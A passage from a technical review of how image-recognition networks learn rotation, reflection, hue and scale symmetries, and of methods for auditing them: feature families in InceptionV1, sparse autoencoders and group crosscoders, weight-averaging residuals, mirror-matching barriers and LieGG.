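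*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) compares how individual channels respond to an image before and after it is rotated. Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a map of where its feature occurs in the image. For each channel's map of the rotated image, the method searches the layer for the channel whose map of the original image, once rotated, correlates best with it. If a channel matches itself, it is invariant. If it matches another channel, the two may be rotated copies, so the method comes close to an automatic search for feature families. Because it compares activations, it does not establish that the copies have matching weights.

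In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the early and middle layers had much more rotation equivariance than invariance, which indicates that they had separate channels for different orientations. Adding rotated digits to the training set made a visible difference only in the late layers. The separate channels in the early layers probably form because even upright digits contain strokes in many directions.

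Data augmentation does affect intermediate layers in other cases. Bruintjes and colleagues trained a 44-layer network on small photographs and measured its response to shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random cropping and RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of changes, both raised equivariance from the middle layers onwards. Horizontal flips had no clear effect. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, lowered equivariance in the middle layers.

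More recent experiments mostly show that augmentation helps. Schlesinger and colleagues found that it increased equivariance in the last layer on most of six tasks, which included image recognition and predicting fluid flow. The exception was colouring photographs, perhaps because colour depends more on texture than on position. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) trained a network to label the regions of a photograph, and augmentation raised the invariance score at its narrowest layer from 0.09 to about 0.18. Networks can also learn a symmetry from some data without augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports that equivariance error fell as networks were trained on more samples of turbulent flow. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall, where the flow has more of a preferred direction.

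Gruver and colleagues found that larger models were more equivariant, while Bruintjes and colleagues found less shift equivariance in the intermediate layers of wider networks. These findings are compatible because the first is about outputs and the second is about layers. When Bruintjes and colleagues made a network two, four and eight times as wide, its final invariance stayed about the same. They suggest that a small network has more reason to store features efficiently. The experiment can't settle whether large models contain fewer families, because it measured shifts, which a convolutional network handles by reusing the same channel everywhere.

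In large models too, equivariance differed between the intermediate layers and the output. Bruintjes and colleagues compared four convolutional networks with a vision transformer and a related design called MLP-Mixer, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The convolutional networks were more equivariant to rotation in the intermediate layers, but the vision transformer was the most equivariant after the final pooling step. Across the six models, accuracy correlated almost perfectly with shift equivariance in the final layer and more weakly with it in the early and middle layers. Accuracy correlated little with rotation equivariance before pooling. Six models are too few to put much weight on these correlations.

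### Networks that unlearn a built-in symmetry

Training can also weaken a symmetry that the designer built in. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) studies group convolutional networks, whose filters are exact copies of one another rotated by quarter turns. Subsampling, where a layer processes blocks of pixels and moves more than one pixel from one block to the next, can break the symmetry.

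Take a picture five pixels wide and a layer that uses blocks two pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, starting from the top left. It covers the first four columns and rows and ignores the last of each. After a quarter turn, a different edge of the original picture falls into the ignored strip, so the layer works from different pixels. The layer is exactly equivariant only if

(i − k) mod s = 0,

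where i is the width of its input, k the width of a block and s the step. In other words, the blocks must fit with nothing left over.

Changing a picture's width by one pixel can therefore determine whether the symmetry is exact. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small network with kernel size 3 and stride 2 to tell a picture from its own quarter turn, which an invariant network cannot do. With pictures 32 pixels wide, dividing 32 − 3 = 29 by the stride leaves a remainder of 1, and the network learned to tell them apart perfectly. With pictures 33 pixels wide, there is no remainder, and the network could not tell them apart.

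That network was trained to break the symmetry, but others broke it during ordinary training. On ImageNet, the equivariance error in the network's last stage rose above its value before training. This might be useful, since most photographs have a right way up. But the last-stage error also rose slightly on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images whose orientation is arbitrary. Edixhoven and colleagues could not explain this rise but suggested that the network may exploit unknown biases in the data.

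They then compared networks that satisfy the formula in every layer with networks that don't, and with ordinary convolutional networks. The table gives accuracy in percent on the standard test images and on the same images averaged over all four quarter turns.

| Dataset | Test images | Exact symmetry | Inexact symmetry | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.41 | 94.80 | 93.20 |
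| CIFAR-10 | Four turns | 93.41 | 79.19 | 52.68 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.55 | 72.48 | 70.00 |
| ImageNet | Four turns | 72.55 | 60.01 | 48.10 |
| PatchCamelyon | Standard | 87.40 | 87.52 | 85.35 |
| PatchCamelyon | Four turns | 87.40 | 86.66 | 82.43 |

On standard images, the inexact networks did about as well as the exact ones or slightly better, so an auditor can't tell them apart by ordinary accuracy. Comparing weights doesn't help either, because the filters match perfectly in both kinds, but the inexact networks apply the rotated filters to different pixels. An auditor who relies on matching weights also has to check the input size, block width and step of every layer.

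### What a low average means for a single input

A low average error limits how many of the tested pairs can have a large error. Because the KL divergence is never negative, an average of 0.01 means that at most 1% of the tested pairs can have a divergence of 1 or more. With two classes, the divergence is about 1 when the probability of one class drops from 99% to 35%.

The average divergence doesn't show how the error is distributed across pairs. An average of 0.01 could mean that every pair has a divergence of 0.01, in which case no class probability changes by more than about 7 percentage points. It could also mean that 99 pairs in 100 match perfectly and the remaining one has a divergence of 1, which is the kind of exception an auditor is looking for.

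In practice, errors cluster on rare inputs. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers on handwritten Japanese characters, each rotated by a random angle. The training set had 7,864 images, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. The networks were much less invariant to rotation on the small classes. The same happened with changes in background brightness and stroke thickness. Showing the rare images more often narrowed the gap but did not close it, because this added no new rotations of those images.

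An average weighted by class size would barely reflect this. Suppose the invariance error is 2 for the smallest class and 0.01 for every other class. The smallest class makes up 0.06% of the training images, so the overall average is about 0.011. Measuring the error separately for each class would reveal the problem.

The average also applies only to the kind of data tested. Gruver and colleagues found that image classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images unlike anything in their training data. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and vision transformers.

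A better report would give the symmetry error for each input. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, did this for a transformer that predicts the properties of groups of atoms. For each structure, they rotated the input in many ways, rotated the predictions back, and measured how much these varied. The median ratio of this variation to the model's total error on the same structure was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. An auditor would want to start with the structures that have the highest ratios.

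In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) calculated what share of a model's loss came from imperfect symmetry. In three molecular models, that share fell to about 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. In one of them, VoxMol, which represents molecules as 3D grids, it fell from 80% to about 2%, then rose to 5–10% as the rest of the loss kept shrinking. Even a small symmetry error on every input would not show that the internal features match.

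Shen and colleagues then checked VoxMol's internal activations. They rotated the activations for a molecule and compared them with the activations for the rotated molecule. The median similarity was 0.6, about the same as for two different molecules, so they concluded that the internal representation was not equivariant. But if they rotated only the grid, they could have missed feature families whose members are in different channels.

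## Image models inspected neuron by neuron

Finding a family whose members are in different channels requires examining the channels themselves. A team based mainly at OpenAI did this for InceptionV1, a 2014 network trained on ImageNet, and published the results in 2020 and 2021. The team counted each channel as one neuron. This work introduced the idea of studying one member in place of a whole family.

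### Which families occur in which layers

Olah and colleagues found that each kind of family is common in some layers and rare in others.

| Transformation | Examples | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curve, line and edge detectors | Early layers |
| Scale | Circle detectors | Small circles in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Hue | Detectors for one hue surrounded by the opposite hue | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
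| Hue and rotation | Detectors for one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other | Early layers |
| Reflection | Detectors for dog snouts, S-curves, or a human beside an animal | Middle layers |

The range of orientations a family of detectors has to cover depends on the symmetry of the feature. A curve looks the same only after a full turn, so curve detectors have to cover 360 degrees. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors cover only 180 degrees, and detectors for some cross-hatched textures cover only 90.

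Hue and rotation can overlap. If a picture has red on the left and cyan on the right, turning it by 180 degrees has the same effect as swapping the two hues. Six hues and eight orientations would therefore give 48 combinations but only 24 different detectors. An auditor who treated hue and rotation as independent would report 24 detectors as missing, even though they would only duplicate the others.

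Scale families are easy to overlook because their members are usually in different layers. A method that compares channels within one layer, like that of Bruintjes and colleagues, would not find them.

### How the copies connect

A circuit can build a family out of invariant features, merge a family into one invariant feature, or connect one family to another.

High-low frequency detectors are a family of neurons built from invariant features. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in the fourth layer that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Each neuron prefers a different direction, and together they cover the full circle. The strongest weights into all fifteen come from the same two groups of neurons in the third layer, one for fine texture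 and one for smooth. Neither group as a whole is very sensitive to direction. If a detector responds to fine texture on the left, the fine-texture group excites it from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the smooth-texture group does the opposite. Rotating this arrangement gives the weights of the other detectors, so an auditor would have to understand two groups of neurons and one arrangement of weights instead of fifteen separate detectors.

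One neuron in the third layer responds to a contrast between two textures. It seems to have a direction already, so Schubert and colleagues expected its weights to one of the detectors to form a positive stripe down the middle, but the weights follow the pattern of the fine-texture group instead.

The circuit from curves to circles merges a family of curve detectors, covering every orientation, into a circle detector. Each curve detector excites the circle detector from the part of the circle where its curve would lie. The network repeats this circuit at different sizes. Detectors for small curves in the third layer feed a small circle detector in the fourth, and detectors for large curves in the fifth feed a large circle detector in the sixth.

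*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces another merging circuit, which InceptionV1 uses to recognise dog heads facing left or right. Two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, run through three layers and inhibit each other. Later neurons respond to a head facing either way. Some parts of a head also influence these later neurons without going through either pathway, so an auditor who studied the left-facing pathway and mirrored the result would miss part of the circuit.

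Olah and colleagues illustrated a connection between two families with four curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, in each of two successive layers. The weight condition would reduce the 16 connections, each a 5-by-5 grid of weights, to four. Between detectors of the same orientation, the grid has positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron is therefore most active when the earlier detector fires at every point along the arc. Between detectors of opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, and both patterns rotate with the curve.

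The published grids are a simplification. Each combines the weights of two consecutive steps and leaves out the ReLU between them.

### Three tests of the curve detectors

The simplest test is to rotate an image that activates one curve detector. The neuron's activation gradually falls, and the neuron for the next orientation becomes active. The team also drew artificial curves, some of which produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for ordinary images. Straight lines and sharp corners did not produce strong activations. These tests establish that curves activate the neurons, but *Zoom In* acknowledges that the neurons might also respond to some other, rare kind of image. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger would have to consider that possibility.

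Rotating images tests only the activations. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of the weights by building a curve-detecting network and setting its weights by hand. Its neurons responded to artificial curves approximately as InceptionV1's do, across a range of sizes and orientations, but were less robust to changes of colour and texture. Setting the roughly 50,000 weights by hand was feasible largely because so many are rotated versions of a few patterns.

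The handmade network shows that the team's algorithm is enough to detect curves, but the original neurons may do other things too. InceptionV1's curve detectors also have many smaller incoming weights whose role the team did not understand.

For the last test, Olah and colleagues trained a new network, roughly modelled on InceptionV1, in which they forced half of the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. The network learned detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bends and the direction in which fur parts, and InceptionV1 has families of all four. The constraint guaranteed that families would form but didn't determine which features they would contain, so the match is evidence that the team had identified real families. The new network classified images very badly, but nobody had tried to tune it, so the result doesn't show that forced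 symmetry reduces accuracy.

### The missing curve detectors

The responses of InceptionV1's ten main curve detectors leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations, so the detectors are less evenly spaced than the idealised ten described earlier.

A gap might be a true exception, where the layer responds poorly to curves at that angle, or the layer might represent those curves with a combination of neurons. One clue was that InceptionV1 also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and partly cover the gaps.

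Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the missing members of the curve detector family. Gorton trained one, with eight times as many features as neurons, on the branch of the fifth layer where most of the curve detectors are. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to artificial curves at angles for which there was no neuron, filling several of the gaps.

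Gorton also examined a double-curve neuron. It split mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. The third might have been an error of the autoencoder, so Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty grew, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened, as expected if the double-curve feature were an error.

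At least some of the gaps are therefore probably due to superposition rather than true exceptions. An auditor who listed only neurons would have recorded some family members as missing even though the layer represents them. If Cammarata's later argument against superposition in InceptionV1 is right, the double-curve neurons would need another explanation, but the layer would still carry information about curves at the missing angles.

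Gorton describes the paper as a very early report based on examples and does not count the remaining gaps. Gorton also examines only how the new features respond, so we don't know whether their weights match those of the other curve detectors. In a follow-up experiment on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there. An autoencoder trained on one branch can therefore miss part of a feature.

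Counting family members may also be the wrong approach. If the layer stores orientation as a continuous quantity, a larger autoencoder could split it into more curve detectors, so their number would depend partly on the autoencoder's size. Gorton has mentioned evidence that the curve features form a continuous shape. In that case, an auditor would do better to measure the response at every angle and look for where it is weak or unusual.

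### Finding families automatically

Later in 2024 Gorton, in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), automated part of the search. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a group crosscoder reads the activations for an untransformed image and predicts the activations for every transformed version of it. If x₀ is the list of activations for the original image, the crosscoder computes

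h = ReLU(W₁x₀ + b₁) and x̂ = W₂h + b₂.

h is the list of features, and x̂ is the predictions for all versions of the image, placed end to end. Training reduces the squared error of x̂, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Each feature has a long vector with one block for each transformation. Each block is the feature's contribution to the layer's activations after that transformation.

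Take a simplified case with only quarter turns and four curve neurons: north, east, south and west. A feature for north-facing curves would have the blocks (north, east, south, west), because each quarter turn activates the next neuron. A feature for east-facing curves would have (east, south, west, north). Moving the blocks along by one place makes the two identical, so they belong to the same family. Gorton compares every pair of features in this way:

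S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ),

where dᵢ is the vector for feature i, and g rearranges the blocks. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The blocks also show a feature's own symmetry. A line detector would have (vertical, horizontal, vertical, horizontal), which matches itself after half a turn.

Gorton applied the method to the fifth layer of InceptionV1 with 32 transformations: 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip. The features formed clusters on a two-dimensional map of their similarities, and these clusters largely corresponded to the families people had found by hand. As expected, a curve feature matched itself only after a full turn and a line feature after half a turn. The boundaries between families were much less clear on a similar map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

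The paper gives no score for how well the clusters agree with the handmade families, so readers have to judge from the maps. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is uneven, because only the crosscoder's similarity measure searches for the best of 32 rearrangements. This search would bring rotated copies together even if the two methods had learned equally good features. The researcher also has to choose the transformations in advance, and a search over rotations and flips would not link dog heads with long snouts to those with short ones.

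### One feature for a whole family

A group crosscoder still lists each member of a family separately. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the list with a single feature and a rule for transforming it. They later expanded this work into *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*. Write ψ(x) for a layer's activations and g for a quarter turn. The method assumes that one matrix M describes the effect of the turn on every image:

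ψ(gx) ≈ Mψ(x).

The autoencoder learns to produce the same features for an image in all four positions, and the matrix M is trained separately to predict how the activations change. The method reconstructs the activations for an image turned twice by reconstructing those for the unturned image and applying M twice. It learns a second matrix for groups that include flips.

The first version of the work used synthetic images. The expanded version added 10,000 galaxy images and 41,906 blood cell images. The table gives the share of the variation in the turned images' activations that M explained, and the share explained by assuming that a turn changes nothing.

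| Network | Learned matrix | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, synthetic shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 |
| Small fully connected network, synthetic shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 |
| Pretrained vision transformer, synthetic shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| Pretrained galaxy model | 0.942 | 0.908 |
| Pretrained blood-cell model | 0.883 | 0.777 |

The three pretrained models were already close to invariant, so there was less variation for M to explain. In the blood-cell model, about 12% of the variation did not follow the shared matrix. If one member of a family behaved differently, the difference would be in that 12%, and an auditor who read only the list of features would miss it.

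Erdogan and Lucic then tested how useful the features were by training simple classifiers on them. For the synthetic shapes, a classifier might have to determine whether an image contained a C-shape in a certain position and orientation. The classifiers were graded by F1 score, which is 1 if a classifier finds every case with no false alarms. In one typical setting, with four features kept, the best equivariant autoencoder scored 0.511 on questions about shape, position and orientation together, and the best ordinary one scored 0.343. On questions about shape alone, the scores were 0.747 and 0.667. Across 80 combinations of task and settings, the best of three equivariant versions beat the best of four ordinary autoencoders 79 times. In the remaining case, the ordinary autoencoder that won had four times as many features.

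Part of this advantage may come from the design of the test. The equivariant method needs the image's rotation angle as an input to turn a reconstruction back to the image's actual orientation, while an ordinary autoencoder has to get the angle from the activations. The equivariant versions also did best on galaxies and blood cells, where this can't be the explanation because the classifiers used only the invariant features.

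On these real images, the ordinary autoencoders generally reconstructed the activations more accurately than the equivariant ones, even though their features were less useful. Among the three equivariant versions tested on galaxies, the one with the best reconstructions produced the worst classifiers.

To see why, Erdogan and Lucic made artificial data from up to 32 known features compressed into 16 dimensions. As the features overlapped more, the equivariant autoencoders recovered them better than the ordinary ones did, though they reconstructed the data less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary autoencoders learn directions that match no real feature but help to reconstruct many inputs. In the small convolutional and fully connected networks, however, the equivariant autoencoders tended to do better on both reconstruction and feature quality.

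Group crosscoders and equivariant autoencoders could shorten the search for families, but an auditor would still have to check the wiring separately.

### Chosen examples and the work behind them

Olah and colleagues chose many of their examples for clarity. They picked the four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, and hue detectors with a simple circuit. Some other colour neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. Chosen examples can show that matching circuits exist, but not how common they are or how closely a typical one fits the pattern. Olah and colleagues wrote that the "vast majority" of early-layer features seem to be equivariant to rotation, hue, scale or a combination of these, but they did not measure the share.

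The evidence from other networks is also informal. The team found curve detectors in the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in three other networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, they reported candidates for only three directions. Olah and colleagues described their own evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal.

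This work took thousands of hours. The first five layers of InceptionV1 have 1,056 neurons, which the team sorted into families partly by judgement. Some of the groups were only convenient categories. The team could usually understand the basics of a family at a glance, but verifying the details took much longer. They expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months. For that study, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand to check what one of the ten responds to. Because the sorting was laborious, the team concentrated on that one neuron and took the main conclusions to apply to the other nine.

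## Finding symmetries in the weights

Sorting neurons into families by hand is slow, but an auditor who can specify a symmetry in advance can test for it with simple arithmetic on the weights. Other methods search for copied neurons or for the symmetry itself, but each misses some cases, and several need data as well as weights.

### The averaging test

The test averages the weights between two layers over every transformation in the group:

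W_sym = (1/|G|) Σ_g ρ_out(g)⁻¹ W ρ_in(g).

W is the table of weights, and |G| is the number of transformations. For each transformation g, ρ_in(g) moves the activation of every sending neuron to that neuron's transformed copy, and ρ_out(g) does the same for the receiving neurons. The result, W_sym, is the symmetric part of W. The residual is the rest:

R = W − W_sym.

For curve detectors, this means sorting the weights into sets whose members the symmetry requires to be equal, then replacing each weight with the average of its set. If the weights in each set are already equal, the residual is zero.

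The squared weights of the symmetric part and of the residual add up to the squared weights of W, so the residual's share of that total is a natural score for asymmetry. A score of zero means perfect symmetry. If n detectors feed n others, the symmetric part has only n free values, compared with n² in W. The expected score for random weights is therefore 1 − 1/n, which is 75% for four detectors and 99% for a hundred.

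Suppose four detectors, 90 degrees apart, feed four detectors in the next layer. The weight is 2 between detectors of the same orientation, −0.5 if they differ by a quarter turn in either direction, and −1 if they are opposite. One of the −1 weights then changes to 3:

| | From 0° | From 90° | From 180° | From 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 0° | 2 | −0.5 | **3** | −0.5 |
| To 90° | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
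| To 180° | −1 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| To 270° | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 |

The four weights between opposite detectors are now −1, −1, −1 and 3. They average 0, so the symmetric part has 0 in all four places, and the residual has the original four weights there and 0 everywhere else. The squares of the residual's entries add up to 12 and those of the whole table add up to 30, so the residual accounts for 40% of the squared weight.

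Suppose a family has a hundred detectors, each with the same four nonzero incoming weights as before, and a single −1 changes to 3. The average of the hundred corresponding weights, including the changed one, is −0.96. The residual is 3.96 at the changed weight and −0.04 at each of the other 99. The squared residuals sum to 15.84, which is 2.8% of the sum of all the squared weights, 558.

An auditor who looked only at the score would think this network almost perfectly symmetric, although it contains the same exception as the small one. The exception is visible in the residual, where the largest entry, 3.96, is 99 times the size of any other. In general, changing one weight by δ in a set of n leaves an entry of δ(1 − 1/n) in the residual. As n grows, this entry approaches δ, while its share of the total squared weight shrinks towards zero.

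In a small family, the exception also distorts the average. Three of the four weights between opposite detectors in the table above are −1, but the corresponding weight in the symmetric part is 0. Using the median of each set instead of the average would give −1, and the only remaining difference would be 4, at the changed weight.

An exception can also consist of many small changes. Suppose all hundred incoming weights of one detector in the large family are 0.4 too high. The residual's share is again 2.8%, but no entry in the residual exceeds 0.4. The auditor would have to add up the squared residual for each neuron to see that this detector accounts for 99% of the total.

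The arithmetic takes one pass through the weights, but the auditor has to supply the group, the members of each family and their order. A mistake in the order can ruin the result. If the four-by-four table has no exception but the auditor swaps the 90-degree and 180-degree detectors in the second layer, the residual's share rises from zero to 80%, slightly more than expected for random weights.

### Matching neurons to their copies

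An auditor can often guess the symmetry, such as mirror reflection, without knowing which neurons are copies of each other. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) solved this by comparing image classifiers with mirrored versions of themselves.

They first flipped every filter in a network horizontally, so that the flipped network treats a mirrored picture roughly as the original treats the unmirrored one. They then ran both networks on training images, measured how similarly each pair of channels in a layer responded, and found the one-to-one pairing with the greatest similarity. They reordered the flipped network's channels to match the original's and averaged the two networks' weights.

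If every filter is symmetric or has a mirrored twin with matching connections, the reordered network is the same as the original, and averaging changes nothing. Otherwise the averaged network is likely to be less accurate. Bökman and Kahl call the fraction of accuracy lost the barrier:

barrier = (mean accuracy of the two networks − accuracy of the averaged network) / mean accuracy of the two networks.

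This is the averaging test for a group with two members, the flip and the transformation that does nothing, provided that channels pair up mutually. The averaged network keeps only the symmetric part of the weights, so the barrier measures how much the network's accuracy depended on the residual. (Bökman and Kahl also rescaled the averaged channels, because the average of two imperfect copies varies less than either copy does.)

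The researchers trained about 20 networks of each type on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and examined larger networks trained on ImageNet. The table includes the invariance error, the difference between the outputs for a picture and its mirror image divided by the average size of the outputs.

| Network and training | Accuracy (%) | Invariance error | Barrier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
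| CIFAR-10, no flipped images | 87.9 | 0.410 | 4.98 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped images added | 90.1 | 0.282 | 4.00 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped images and a penalty for changed outputs | 89.2 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetry built in | 89.9 | almost 0 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, newer recipe | 80.3 | 0.284 | 5.45 |
| ImageNet, older recipe | 76.1 | 0.228 | 3.84 |
| ImageNet, older recipe and a penalty | 75.4 | 0.070 | 0.54 |
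| ImageNet, four networks trained without labels | 68.3–75.3 | 0.160–0.292 | 8.1–16.6 |

The networks with built-in symmetry should have a barrier of exactly zero. The matching method sometimes paired the wrong channels in them, so their measured barrier of 0.09% gives a rough idea of the method's own error. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with a penalty had barriers close to that. In the first layer of one of them, each filter was nearly symmetric or had a mirrored twin. When training makes a network's output almost invariant, its layers seem to become nearly symmetric too.

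Flipped training images alone had a much weaker effect, lowering the barrier only from 4.98% to 4.00%, perhaps because photographs already show most things facing both ways. Still, averaging one of these networks with its mirror image lowered accuracy far less than averaging two separately trained ImageNet networks of the same design does. The drop was 4.4 percentage points with the newer recipe and 2.9 with the older one, compared with about 20 for separately trained networks.

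The networks trained without labels don't fit the pattern. Three of the four had a lower invariance error than either network trained with labels and no penalty, but all four had a higher barrier. Bökman and Kahl found this curious because these networks are trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of a picture, including flipped ones. An auditor therefore can't use output stability alone to rank networks by how well their weights match.

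A low barrier doesn't rule out exceptions either. Averaging removes the residual, including any exception in it, but this hardly changes test accuracy if the exception matters only for rare inputs. If it affects one test image in 10,000, removing it can change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Why the copies might be missing

Bökman and Kahl also constructed equivariant networks with layers that aren't equivariant. One has an idle neuron, much like the example from Shahverdi and colleagues. Another would be harder for an auditor to dismiss. Suppose every picture of some animal shows one ear pointing left and one pointing right. A small network can recognise the animal with a detector for left-pointing ears alone. Mirroring the picture turns the right-pointing ear into a left-pointing one, so the detector still responds and the output stays the same.

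The network is invariant on this data even though it has no detector for right-pointing ears. An auditor who inferred from the network's behaviour that it had one would be wrong, and the network could misclassify a picture in which only the right-pointing ear is visible. Bökman and Kahl found that a small network can even perform better this way, because it doesn't use neurons on redundant detectors.

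They nevertheless conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on mirror-symmetric data come close to having matching layers. As in the argument for ensembles, they start from the fact that training is just as likely to produce the flipped network as the original. They combine this with a 2022 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most pairs of networks trained on the same task can be averaged without loss once their neurons are reordered in the right way. If this applies to a network and its flipped version, flipping the filters must have nearly the same effect as reordering the channels, which is the weight condition for a mirror symmetry. This would explain why a single network has feature families, which the ensemble theorems do not explain. But the argument rests on an unproved conjecture, and the barriers of 4% to 5% show that it holds only approximately.

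The method searches only for reorderings of neurons. A transformation of the activations before ReLU that matches a transformation after it can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, and Bökman and Kahl left out the multiplication. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and threshold and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function, so two perfect copies can have quite different weights. An auditor who compares weights directly should first rescale every neuron to a common size. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* describes a related problem with batch normalisation, which brings activations to a standard spread. It cancels any scaling of the incoming weights, so the auditor can learn little from their size.

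### Ordering neurons by their connections

In principle, the auditor can also find the order of a family from the weights alone. For two detectors, the auditor multiplies their incoming weights from each sending neuron and adds up the products. In the four-detector table without the exception, the total is 5.5 for a detector paired with itself, −1 for detectors a quarter turn apart and −3.5 for opposite detectors. These totals don't depend on the order in which the auditor lists the sending neurons.

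Each detector therefore has two neighbours with a total of −1 and one opposite with a total of −3.5. Placing neighbours side by side gives the order around the circle, but not the starting point or the direction. The auditor needs no data and doesn't have to guess that the family represents rotation. Totals spaced equally around the circle would suggest a rotation group, and neurons that only pair off would suggest a reflection.

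However, an exception can make the ordering wrong. With the changed weight of 3, the total for the 0-degree and 180-degree detectors rises from −3.5 to 4.5, while the totals for the 0-degree detector and its true neighbours fall from −1 to −3. The auditor would then place these opposite detectors next to each other. The risk is greatest in small families, where one weight makes up a large part of each total.

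Real families are also rarely evenly spaced. InceptionV1's ten main curve detectors leave gaps in the circle of orientations, so no reordering of them corresponds exactly to a rotation by a fixed angle. An auditor could plot each weight against the difference in orientation between the two neurons it connects, fit a smooth curve and look for points far from it, instead of averaging sets of weights that should be equal.

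Searching for an order can also mislead, because four detectors in each of two layers can be ordered in 24 × 24 = 576 ways, and the best of these will look more symmetric than a typical one even if the weights are random. A fair comparison would run the same search on shuffled weights.

### Solving for an unknown symmetry

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, found a way to recover a continuous symmetry, such as rotation by any angle, that nobody has named in advance. Their method looks for a generator, a matrix h that describes how a transformation begins to move each input. Repeating this small movement produces the whole range of transformations, written e^(th) for an amount t. If the network's output F is invariant, then for every input x

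Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂xᵢ) hᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0.

The Lie derivative evaluates the same kind of expression for a transformation the researcher chose. LieGG treats the entries of h as unknowns, and each example in the data gives one equation.

Take F = x₁² + 2x₂², which changed under rotation in the earlier example. The equation becomes

2x₁²h₁₁ + 2x₁x₂h₁₂ + 4x₁x₂h₂₁ + 4x₂²h₂₂ = 0.

The symmetry condition holds for all inputs only if h₁₁ and h₂₂ are zero and h₁₂ = −2h₂₁. This generator moves each point around an ellipse, and F has the same value everywhere on that ellipse. An auditor who tested only rotation would have concluded that F had no such symmetry.

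A trained network satisfies the equations only approximately, so LieGG collects them into one matrix and finds the choices of h that come closest to solving them all. The smaller the remaining error for each h, the more nearly invariant the network is to the corresponding transformation.

Moskalev and colleagues tested LieGG on an ordinary network trained to compute a function of two five-dimensional vectors. The function depended only on the lengths of the vectors and the angle between them, so rotating both together left it unchanged. LieGG recovered the generators of five-dimensional rotation, even when the network was trained on few examples. Training on more examples made the network more invariant. LieGG also correctly gave a perfect score to an untrained network with the symmetry built in.

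Images have too many inputs for this to work without restrictions. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, so h would have 614,656 unknown entries. Moskalev and colleagues considered only transformations that multiply each pixel's coordinates by a 2-by-2 matrix, which leaves four unknowns. These transformations include rotation, scaling, stretching and shearing, but not shifts or changes of colour. With this restriction, the researcher has in effect already guessed what kind of symmetry to look for on images.

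LieGG also can't find a mirror flip, because no series of small movements leads from a picture to its reflection. It uses the gradients of the output, so it finds symmetries of the network's function but doesn't locate copies inside the network. An auditor could use it to decide which group to try, then look for the families by matching neurons.

### Symmetries that the weights cannot show

A network can learn a symmetry perfectly and still have weights that seem to lack it. *Observable- and Positional-Encoding-Dependent Symmetry Readout from Neural Network Weights* (Chiba, Sugiyama and Uranishi, 2026) demonstrated this with small networks that represent two-dimensional shapes. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its distance from the edge of the shape, as a negative number if the point is inside.

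Networks of this kind usually begin with a positional encoding, which turns the coordinates into a longer list of sines and cosines. One common encoding treats the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately, with terms such as sin(πx₁) and cos(πx₂). A quarter turn swaps the coordinates and reverses one sign, so it rearranges the encoded values and changes some of their signs, which a matrix ρ(g) can describe exactly. A turn of 120 degrees mixes the two coordinates inside each term, so no matrix can produce the result from the original list.

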